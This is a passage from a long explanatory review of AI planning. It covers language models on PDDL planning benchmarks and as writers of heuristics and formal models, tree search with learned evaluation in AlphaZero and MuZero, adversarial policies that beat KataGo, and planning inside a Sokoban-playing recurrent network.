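All three guarantees also apply to the written model, not the world. Someone has to write that model, and small mistakes can ruin it. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery task whose file is well formed but omits the fact that two places are connected, so the truck cannot move and no plan exists. Specialists make mistakes too. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) reports a task in the 2023 competition's training set in which a robot stood on a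 tile that the file also listed as clear, so another robot could drive onto it.

### The early verdict on language models

A language model needs no special file format, and its training text already covers a good deal about trucks and cities. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues built *PlanBench* (2022) to test whether such models could reason about actions and their effects. Planning software generates its questions and checks the answers. Many of the tasks come from Blocksworld, where an arm rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure but replaces the familiar names, so a model cannot rely on training text about blocks.

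The early results were poor, and some models solved none of the disguised tasks. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) reports that early models found plans only in the simplest cases, where the solution closely resembled an example in the prompt. Kambhampati concluded that language models retrieve something like a plan from memory without working out what each action does.

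Kambhampati and colleagues proposed the LLM-Modulo framework, in which a language model generates a plan and external checkers test it (described in Cao, Men and colleagues' 2025 survey, *Large Language Models for Planning*). If the plan starts with loading the package, a checker can report that the truck is not in Paris, and the model then generates another plan. The combination is sound if the checkers test everything that matters, but it is not complete, because the model may never generate a plan that works, even if one exists.

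Other researchers put a search procedure around the model, as in the "tree of thoughts" method. The search program uses the language model to generate possible next states and to check whether a state meets the goal. Planning problems can require millions of these calls, and each one is slow, so these methods limit the depth and breadth of the search. Katz and colleagues point out that these limits make the methods unsound and incomplete without making the results more accurate.

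### 360 new tasks

Newer models write out a long *chain of thought*, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave several of them a much harder test than PlanBench. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition, to reduce the risk that a model had seen the solutions in training. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

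Each language model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. A program called VAL checked the models' plans step by step, and only valid plans counted.

The researchers then repeated the test with every action, relation and object renamed as a random string. The new names make no difference to a classical planner. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain the main competitors solved, with the score on the renamed version after the slash.

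| Domain | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (rearrange stacks) | 28 | 29 | 21 / 12 | 34 / 31 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 18 | 23 | 38 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
| Floortile (robots paint a pattern) | 10 | 21 | 10 / 3 | 25 / 18 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 45 | 35 / 28 | 36 / 35 |
| Rovers (collect and send data) | 34 | 31 | 14 / 10 | 16 / 15 |
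| Sokoban (push boxes) | 21 | 22 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
| Spanner (collect tools, tighten nuts) | 15 | 30 | 45 / 38 | 45 / 44 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 33 | 27 / 21 | 30 / 34 |
| Total of 360 | 204 | 234 | 205 / 152 | 245 / 231 |

Models improved very quickly between generations. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20, none of them disguised. Within the Gemini family, the score on the standard tasks rose from 161 for 2.5 Pro to 233 for 3 Pro and 245 for 3.1 Pro.

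Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu comes from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats many times. Across the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. Another classical planner, DecStar, solved 38 of the Spanner tasks. Using the best of the three classical planners in each domain would have solved 253 tasks in all, but this requires knowing in advance which one to use. The results show that a language model can compete with the best planners, but not that it has overtaken them in general.

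Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps for a lift problem. A plan fails if any action has an unmet precondition, so to write one this long the model has to track the state with almost no errors.

The disguised tasks were meant to rule out recall, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure. It never recognised the other four domains. Renaming lowered its score by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If it had relied on remembered strategies, the drop should have been larger in the domains it did not recognise. Recall may still have helped with some tasks, since all eight domains were public before the test.

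Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the classical planners, even where they solve as many tasks. The planners ran on one processor core and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 of the standard tasks, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned at much greater length on the disguised tasks than on the standard ones, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words).

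A language model may return a plan that does not work, so its user needs a checker, whereas a classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan. The test also accepted plans of any length, and Corrêa and colleagues know of no way to guarantee a shortest plan using a language model alone.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 360 tasks with later models, which would probably score higher. Jiang and colleagues tested some later models on 600 small Mystery Blocksworld tasks from PlanBench. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 solved none of them, GPT-5.2 solved 6.2 per cent, Claude 4.6 60.5 per cent and GLM-5 82 per cent. But on a set of delivery tasks, GLM-5 solved only 23.2 per cent, while Claude 4.6 solved 56.1 per cent. GPT-5.2's low score is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's results on far larger disguised tasks. The amount of reasoning the testers allowed may explain part of the difference.

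This unevenness is the sceptics' best remaining argument. Lipovetzky (2025), a planning researcher at the University of Melbourne, argued in a talk that even reasoning models could not plan reliably without formal models. A success rate of two thirds is well short of reliable, although the evidence no longer supports the claim that they cannot plan at all.

### Chain of thought as search

A language model has no list of states to examine and no built-in heuristic. If it searches, it must do so in its chain of thought or its internal computations. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such search in Gemini 3 Pro.

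One of the Blocksworld tasks has 50 blocks, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks lie on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16. Moving each of these ten to the table takes two actions, and placing block 3 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 actions. The task file lists the facts in scrambled order, so the model has to trace which block lies on which. The summary of its reasoning shows it following the chain upwards from block 3, listing the seven blocks in the way, doing the same for block 16, and then writing out the moves.

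Across tasks of different sizes, successful runs used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, or roughly 1,000 tokens for a 22-step plan. A search through many alternatives would usually need far more tokens per step as plans got longer, so the linear relationship suggests that the model identified a good procedure and followed it. This is still planning in the sense of working out consequences before acting, but it involves little search. The tasks hardly require any, because the towers do not interfere with one another and the solver can clear each one separately.

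Bohnet and colleagues state that the model follows the shortest possible plan length with near-perfect precision, but their detailed figures are weaker. In a series with between 4 and 220 target blocks, the model solved about 58 per cent of the tasks and found a shortest plan for only 21 per cent. When each tower held two target blocks, which made the order of clearing matter more, it solved about as many tasks but found a shortest plan for only 10 per cent, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary. The classical planners did worse in this experiment. LAMA reached its limit at about 25 target blocks, and A* with a standard admissible heuristic solved none of the tasks. These planners had only 60 seconds per task, compared with the 30 minutes that Corrêa and colleagues allowed.

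Other evidence suggests that longer reasoning improves some parts of planning more than others. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested small open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 1,040 questions covering eight planning skills. Some questions were about single steps, such as which actions are possible in the current state or what state an action leads to. Others were about the whole state space, such as whether any sequence of actions could make a given fact true, or which facts are landmarks.

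The pattern of right and wrong answers fitted a statistical model that multiplies the chances of success on two separate abilities. A respondent with a 90 per cent chance on one part of a question and a 30 per cent chance on the other would answer correctly 27 per cent of the time, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. Accuracy on single steps was higher with larger models and longer chains of thought, but reasoning about the whole state space hardly improved.

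Huang and colleagues also tried to make the models search explicitly. They gave each model files for recording the states still to examine, the states already visited, the dead ends and the candidate answers, much as a search program would. Seven of the eight models that could use the files did no better than with ordinary chain of thought. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on unfamiliar-looking tasks suggest that much larger models may behave differently, but nobody has separated the two abilities in them.

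In the talk *LLM Planning Success*, Sturtevant described language models that reached success rates of 99 per cent or more on Towers of Hanoi and variants of Blocksworld after training on such problems. Sturtevant also found cases where the skill did not carry over to new problems.

### Letting the model write the planner

A language model can instead write something that a classical program uses. Katz and colleagues argue that planning research is heading in this direction. They distinguish three products: a PDDL model for an existing planner, the components of a search program, and a policy in the form of code. The language model writes each product once for a whole family of problems, and people or programs can test it before anyone relies on it.

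Classical planners have long depended on somebody to write the model, and language models can help by writing it in PDDL. The easiest version of this is to translate only the goal. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six language models on goals that video game testers had written in informal language. All six translated more than 92 per cent of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96 per cent. The remaining errors matter because a sound planner will produce a valid plan for the wrong goal without any warning.

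Writing the whole task file is harder. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a planner could read 76.3 per cent of the files written by the small model Llama 3.1-8B, but found a plan for only 9.7 per cent of those. Training the model on examples raised the second figure to 80.1 per cent. Feeding the planner's error messages back to the model added less than one percentage point. The trained model and the Fast Downward planner together solved 87.3 per cent of the Mystery Blocksworld tasks, more than any of the much larger models that planned directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because only their system had a planner to do the searching. The task descriptions also came from fixed templates that covered every fact, and real users would rarely provide such complete descriptions.

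The advantage of having a language model write a formal description for a solver, rather than plan directly, grows with the size of the problem. *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?* (2026) reports that some models wrote perfect formal descriptions of Blocksworld problems with up to 10^165 states, roughly as many as 100 blocks allow. The description grows only in proportion to the number of facts, and the solver searches the states.

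When no planner can read the problem, a language model can write one function that lists the possible next states and another that tests for the goal. A search program can then run these functions millions of times without calling the language model. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this for simulated household tasks in *TESS*, where the language model writes the simulator and the goal test, and A* does the search.

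The model can also write the heuristic. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for heuristics good enough for hill climbing, the method that fails on the London truck at its first step. A program ran each heuristic on small training tasks and looked for a state from which no action lowered the heuristic's estimate. When it found one, it sent the state and the estimates back to the model, which wrote a new version.

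In one Blocksworld task, block 1 is on block 2 and block 3 is on block 4, and the goal is to swap blocks 1 and 3. An early heuristic counted two actions for each of the two misplaced blocks, for an estimate of 4. It added a penalty for a covered destination only when the arm was holding a block, so picking up either block raised the estimate to 5 and hill climbing got stuck. The final version detects from the start that the two blocks are in each other's way, so its estimate starts at 6 and falls to 5 after the first move.

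The model needed 3.4 attempts per domain on average. Hill climbing with the finished heuristics solved about 623 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 298 for greedy best-first search with the FF heuristic. The heuristics had been checked only on small tasks. Most test tasks were much larger, but hill climbing got stuck only once in 2,700 runs. All the other failed runs reached the five-minute time limit.

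Gemini 3.1 Pro has been tested both as a planner and as a writer of heuristics in the same eight domains. Planning directly, it solved 68 per cent of the tasks that Corrêa and colleagues generated. Its heuristics solved 69 per cent of the competition's own tasks, which are similar in size. Direct planning did better in Childsnack, Spanner and Floortile, and the heuristics did better in Miconic, Rovers, Blocksworld and Transport. Direct planning required one long call to the language model for every task, while writing the heuristics required a few calls per domain, after which they ran on an ordinary processor.

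Code from a language model can even support a guarantee of optimality. In LeanPlan, Pereira and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write heuristics in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, along with a proof that each heuristic was admissible. It is enough to prove two simpler properties. The estimate must be 0 in every goal state, and for every action $a$ with cost $c(a)$ that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$,

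$$h(s) \le c(a) + h(s')$$

Each action then lowers the estimate by at most its own cost. Since the estimate ends at 0, it cannot have started higher than the cost of the whole plan.

The heuristic for the lift domain shows what such a proof involves. It counts two actions for every waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for every passenger on board, and one for every other floor where the lift still has to stop. Suppose two passengers are waiting on floor 3 for a lift on the ground floor, and they want to go to floors 5 and 7. The estimate is 4 + 0 + 3 = 7, which is exact if the lift can travel directly between any two floors. Each move brings the lift to a single floor, so it removes at most one stop from the count. Each time a passenger boards or leaves, the passengers' part of the estimate falls by 1. So no action lowers the estimate by more than 1.

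Lean's proof checker accepted proofs for all thirteen domains, including three that the researchers had invented for the experiment. A* with these heuristics found optimal plans for 348 of 1,170 tasks, and Scorpion for 272. Writing a heuristic and its proof took about 70 minutes and cost $17.30 per domain on average. Much of the lead came from the Spanner domain, where the heuristic detects states with too few usable spanners left. Without Spanner, LeanPlan scored 209 on the competition tasks and Scorpion 191. Both planners failed to solve most large tasks within the five-minute limit. Of the 595 competition tasks with more objects than any training task in their domain, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion 13.

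Jendrik Seipp, who worked on all three studies, said at the ICAPS *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that using a language model as the planner is still rarely the best choice, because having it build planner components is faster and cheaper and uses far less energy. The evidence supports this for domains with known rules and many tasks. For a single small task, asking the model for a plan and checking it may well be easier than developing a heuristic.

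Many everyday tasks also lack the complete description that PDDL requires. Katz and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends payments through an app. The assistant may have to contact the service to find out whether a payment is possible, and an instruction to pay "all" friends involves an unknown number of people. For such cases they see most promise in policies written as code, because a program can look something up, act on the answer and repeat the process for each person. However, the language model has to find a correct strategy for the whole family of tasks before it writes the code, and in some domains the strategy has been wrong. Katz and colleagues therefore suggest using code for the routine parts of a task and a search program for the parts that need search.

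## Tree search with learned evaluation in AlphaZero and MuZero

In chess or Go, an opponent chooses every second move, so a program has to find moves that hold up against good replies. The usual method is *tree search*, which starts from the current position and explores the positions that possible moves lead to. AlphaZero and MuZero, two programs from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, combine tree search with a trained neural network that estimates how good each position is.

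### From minimax to Monte Carlo tree search

*Minimax* search assumes that both players will choose their best move. The program looks some number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. After A, the replies lead to positions worth 3 and 5 to White, so Black will choose the 3. After B, they lead to positions worth 1 and 9, so Black will choose the 1. White should therefore play A, even though B could lead to the 9.

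*Alpha-beta* search gets the same answer with less work. Once the program has found that the first move guarantees 3 and that one reply to the second move holds White to 1, it can skip the other reply. The number of positions it can skip depends on the order in which it examines the moves. With 35 legal moves in every position, a typical number for chess, looking six moves ahead leads to about 1.8 billion final positions. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta needs to evaluate only about 86,000 of them.

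In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces this combination of search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue also used it, evaluating over 100 million positions per second according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). These programs score a position with a weighted sum of hand-written features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out that the sum is accurate only in quiet positions, so the programs play out any pending captures and checks before scoring a position.

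This approach failed at Go. A Go position has around 250 legal moves, so the tree grows much faster than in chess, but evaluation was the bigger obstacle. Counting pieces gives a usable first estimate in chess, whereas in Go every stone is worth the same, and whether a group survives may depend on a fight that ends dozens of moves later. Nobody managed to write a good scoring formula for such positions.

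*Monte Carlo tree search*, introduced in 2006, removed the need for an evaluation function. It estimates the value of a position from the results of random games played from there to the end. *Minibal* (2026) describes a cycle of four steps, in which the program selects a line of play in the tree, adds a new position to it, plays a random game from that position and passes the result back up the line. Plaat recalls that this seemed strange to researchers trained on minimax, because random sampling skips some moves by design and they had learned to examine every move in case a harmless-looking one hid a deep attack. It still worked much better than minimax in Go, but for years the programs did not get past strong amateur level.

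DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to tree search. A policy network, first trained on human games, proposed moves. A value network, trained on games the program played against itself, estimated who would win. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used no human games or random playouts and combined the two networks into one. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

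### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, called the *prior*, and a value for the position. The search runs simulations, each adding one position to the tree.

A simulation begins with *selection*. Starting from the position on the board, the program moves down the tree, and at each position it takes the move with the highest score:

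$$\text{score} = Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here $Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ is the prior probability the network assigns to it, $n$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, and $N$ is the number that have tried any move from this position. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried moves. The second term is a bonus that starts large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the search visits them.

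For example, take $c = 1$ and $N = 24$, with values running from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win:

| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Move A has the best average and the highest prior, but the search explores B next because it has tried B only four times. It doesn't choose move C yet, but C's bonus grows with $\sqrt{N}$ and will eventually be large enough for C to be chosen.

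When selection reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it (*expansion*) and runs the network on it once (*evaluation*). It stores the priors with the new position's moves for use in later simulations. In the *backup* step, the program passes the value back along the path. Each move on the path gains one visit, and its $Q$ becomes the average of all the evaluations made below it. Since the players alternate, a position worth 0.7 to one player counts as 0.3 for the other.

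If the evaluation below B is 0.9, B's average rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and its new score is 0.75, so the next simulation explores B again. If the evaluation is 0.1, the average falls to 0.34 and the score to 0.59, so the search returns to A.

After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average value, which may come from a few lucky evaluations. A move collects many visits only if it keeps scoring well as the search explores it further.

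Silver, Hubert and colleagues explain that averaging also reduces the effect of the network's evaluation errors, which tend to cancel out, whereas minimax carries the largest error to the top of the tree because it always picks the extreme value. As the search continues, more visits go to the best moves for each side, and in theory the average approaches the minimax value.

### Training on the results of search

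AlphaZero learns by *self-play*, playing both sides of every game. Its network starts with random weights, and the program's only built-in knowledge of the game is the rules. For each position, the program stores the visit counts from its search and, once the game is over, the result.

Suppose 800 simulations in the example end with 200 visits to A, 560 to B and 40 to C. The shares are 25, 70 and 5 per cent, while the network's priors were 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Training changes the weights so that the network's probabilities $p$ move towards the search's shares $\pi$ and its value $v$ moves towards the result $z$. It does this by reducing

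$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

together with a small penalty on large weights. With the old priors the second part of the formula comes to 1.09. It would fall to 0.75, its lowest possible value, if the network's probabilities matched the shares exactly.

The next search starts with better priors and values, so it finds stronger moves, which become the next training targets. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) says that progress requires the search to test the network's initial assessment of a position. A short search that mostly reproduces the network's priors produces many positions, but the network learns little from them.

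Self-play needs variety too, because two copies of a program that always play the move with the most visits will repeat the same game. AlphaGo Zero picked moves at random, in proportion to their visits, for the first 30 moves of each training game. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the root of the tree so that every move there had some chance of being tried.

### What the search contributes

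AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, after 40 days and 29 million games, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player defeated it within the first day of training.

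They then tested the 40-day network without search by having it play its most probable move. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the network was rated 3,055 alone and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Alone, it was slightly weaker than the AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, it was far stronger than every earlier program. Even after 40 days of training to imitate the search, the network still played much better with it. More training narrows the gap in human terms, and some later chess networks play very well without search.

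In chess, AlphaZero trained for nine hours on 44 million games. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games, so the training required a lot of computation despite its short duration. Klein reports in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* that AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, the leading chess program of the day, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. In shogi, AlphaZero won 90 games and lost 8 against the champion program Elmo.

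The conditions of the chess match may have handicapped Stockfish, which had a fixed minute per move and only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. DeepMind addressed this in 2018 with a 1,000-game match. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, reports that Stockfish ran in a powerful configuration and managed its own time. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It also won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, but since 2020 it has evaluated positions with a small neural network, which suggests that much of AlphaZero's advantage came from learned evaluation.

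AlphaZero's search was selective for a computer, but it still examined far more positions than a human does. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told VentureBeat that a human grandmaster probably looks at about 100 positions per decision. At 80,000 positions a second, AlphaZero would look at almost five million in a minute.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how well additional training computation can substitute for search during play. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks of different sizes on Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of the board, and varied how much they searched when they played. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation allowed about a fifteenfold cut in computation during play without weakening the program, until the search was down to a single position.

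Jones had assumed that computation during play was much less demanding than computation during training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation was that a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare the program for every position that might come up. But training happens once, and search is repeated at every move. At the measured rate, ten times as much training reduces total computation only if the program would otherwise use more than about 9.6 times its original training computation during play. It therefore makes sense to rely more on search for a program that will play a few important matches, and more on training if it will play millions of games.

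Jones also found that a player with twice the computation of its opponent wins about two thirds of the games. Possibly by coincidence, the odds are the same if each player draws a quantity of random numbers proportional to its computation and the highest number wins. Hex has simple rules, and the boards were small enough for the best networks to play perfectly, so the figure of fifteen may not apply to other games, let alone to language models. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar growth in playing strength with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that few such studies exist.

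### MuZero: planning with a learned model

AlphaZero's search depends on a program that applies the game's rules, which is a perfect world model, while MuZero learns its own model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three trained functions that make up MuZero. The first turns recent observations, such as a board or the last 32 screens of a video game, into a list of numbers called the *hidden state*. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third returns a policy and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board.

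MuZero's search is almost the same as AlphaZero's, but it uses the actual game position and its list of legal moves only at the root of the tree. Below the root, it relies on the network to give illegal moves almost no probability, and it can continue a line of play past the end of the game.

For training, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and feeds the first observation and the next five real actions through the model. At each step, the model predicts the reward, the value and the policy that the search recommended, and the program compares these predictions with what happened. Because training uses only these three predictions, the hidden state does not have to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

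*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a *value-equivalent* model. A truck with a worn clutch and a truck with a worn gearbox are in different states, but if both need a day in the workshop and then run equally well, a model can treat them as the same state without making any plan worse. How much a model can leave out depends on the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the more policies and value functions a model has to serve, the fewer models are adequate, until only the true one is left. An agent that plays for a single score can therefore leave out a great deal, but a general agent would have to leave out less, which agrees with the theorem that competence at many goals reveals a model of the environment.

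MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with less computation per position. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested it on 57 Atari video games, where methods without a model had always done best. Its median score was 2,041 per cent of a human tester's, against 1,921 per cent for R2D2, the best earlier program, and it beat R2D2 in 42 of the games. This took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Another version searched its old games again with the newest network to get better training targets from the same data. It reached a median of 731 per cent with 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play.

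Searching during play helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, it kept improving up to ten seconds of search per move, a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, its scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at about 100 simulations. It still did well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the policy network's first choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training, and that the learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

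Search mattered more during training. In Ms. Pacman, the researchers replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning, a standard method that uses no search, and kept the network size and amount of training the same. The new version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. This is only one game, but it supports a middle position on whether planning must be built in, which is that a planner can be essential during training and nearly dispensable afterwards. Go is an exception, because the trained network still plays far better there when it searches.

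### Conditions for success

These programs need either a perfect simulator or a very large amount of experience. A robot cannot practise one task for ten years, and a negotiator cannot replay the same negotiation millions of times. Even with a simulator, self-play takes a lot of computation. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) attributes part of this to starting every game from the empty board, and describes several methods that start from intermediate positions instead. Small games need much less computation. Jones's program reached perfect play in 9 × 9 Hex in about three hours on one graphics card.

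AlphaZero also needs the rules to stay fixed. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess network cannot play shogi. The training method is general, but each agent it produces plays only one game and so falls well short of a general agent.

The search also assumes that the two players have opposed interests and can both see the full position. It evaluates the opponent's moves by reversing the sign of its own value, which is wrong when both players can gain or when three players compete. The search also fails when cards are hidden, because the value of a position then depends on what each player believes as well. Chance is easier to handle, and although the original MuZero model predicts a single outcome for each action, a later extension adds a step that models random events.

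### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

AlphaZero's method still leaves serious weaknesses in Go, even though the game satisfies all these conditions. Idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which protects a player against every opponent in a zero-sum game like Go, so one might expect a program that has played millions of games against itself to be hard to exploit.

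Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an adversary in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers blocked this strategy with a simple rule about passing and repeated the attack.

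The second adversary exploits a deeper fault by inducing KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. In most of these games, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary won 97 per cent of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. With ten million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

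The adversary loses to amateur Go players. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned its strategy from its game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Other people have used the strategy against several other leading Go programs.

Search helps against the attack, but inefficiently, probably because it takes its values from the same network that misjudges the ring. Searching deeper only adds more positions that the network misjudges in the same way, unless the search reaches the capture itself.

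KataGo's developers began starting a small share of training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 per cent of games against the improved network at 4,096 simulations. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others.

A new adversary won 56 per cent of games against a KataGo network from May 2024, which had received much more of this training, even when the network used 65,536 simulations per move. The researchers then ran nine rounds in which the defender and the adversary took turns training against each other. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the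 defender, won 81 per cent at 512 simulations. To test whether KataGo's network design was at fault, the researchers also trained a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. It reached professional level but was vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely encounters positions it wouldn't create, so it can learn a way of judging groups that works in ordinary games but fails on rings. Wang and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents or using the regret-based methods from poker. They also think it plausible that much more training on adversarial positions could make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of resources.

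For some positions, a program can try to prove the outcome instead of relying on the network's evaluation. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines programs that try to prove whether a group of stones will live or die, and save work by ignoring moves too far away to matter. A completed proof covers every relevant reply, so no adversary can defeat it, but it applies to only one local fight.

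## Networks that plan without a built-in planner

MuZero learns its own model of a game, but its designers wrote the search that uses the model. Other networks are given neither a model nor a search program, yet they behave as if they plan. To find out whether they do, researchers have examined their internal computations, most thoroughly in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### The Sokoban network

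In Sokoban, a worker moves around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The worker cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the mistake becomes apparent. Like classical planning in general, the game is PSPACE-complete.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train networks on 10 × 10 levels with four boxes. A network received a picture of the level and chose a move. It earned 10 points for finishing the level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target, and lost a little for every step.

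Their best design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three layers of memory, each laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Each update uses the same rule to change every square's numbers, based on their old values and those of the neighbouring squares. The network runs through its three layers three times before every move, and the memory carries over to the next move.

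After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99 per cent of levels it had not trained on. An agent with a built-in model for simulating future moves solved 84 per cent. With seven boxes instead of four, the DRC's success rate fell by 3.5 per cent, compared with 34 per cent reported for the simulating agent.

Guez and colleagues found the clearest outward sign of planning when they made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, although the picture had not changed and the network had received no further training. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a DRC network also gains time by pacing in circles at the start of a level without being made to, and that training encourages this.

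Such behaviour could still come from rules of thumb that take several rounds of computation to settle. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by its effects, so their experiments could not rule this out.

### Reading and changing the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

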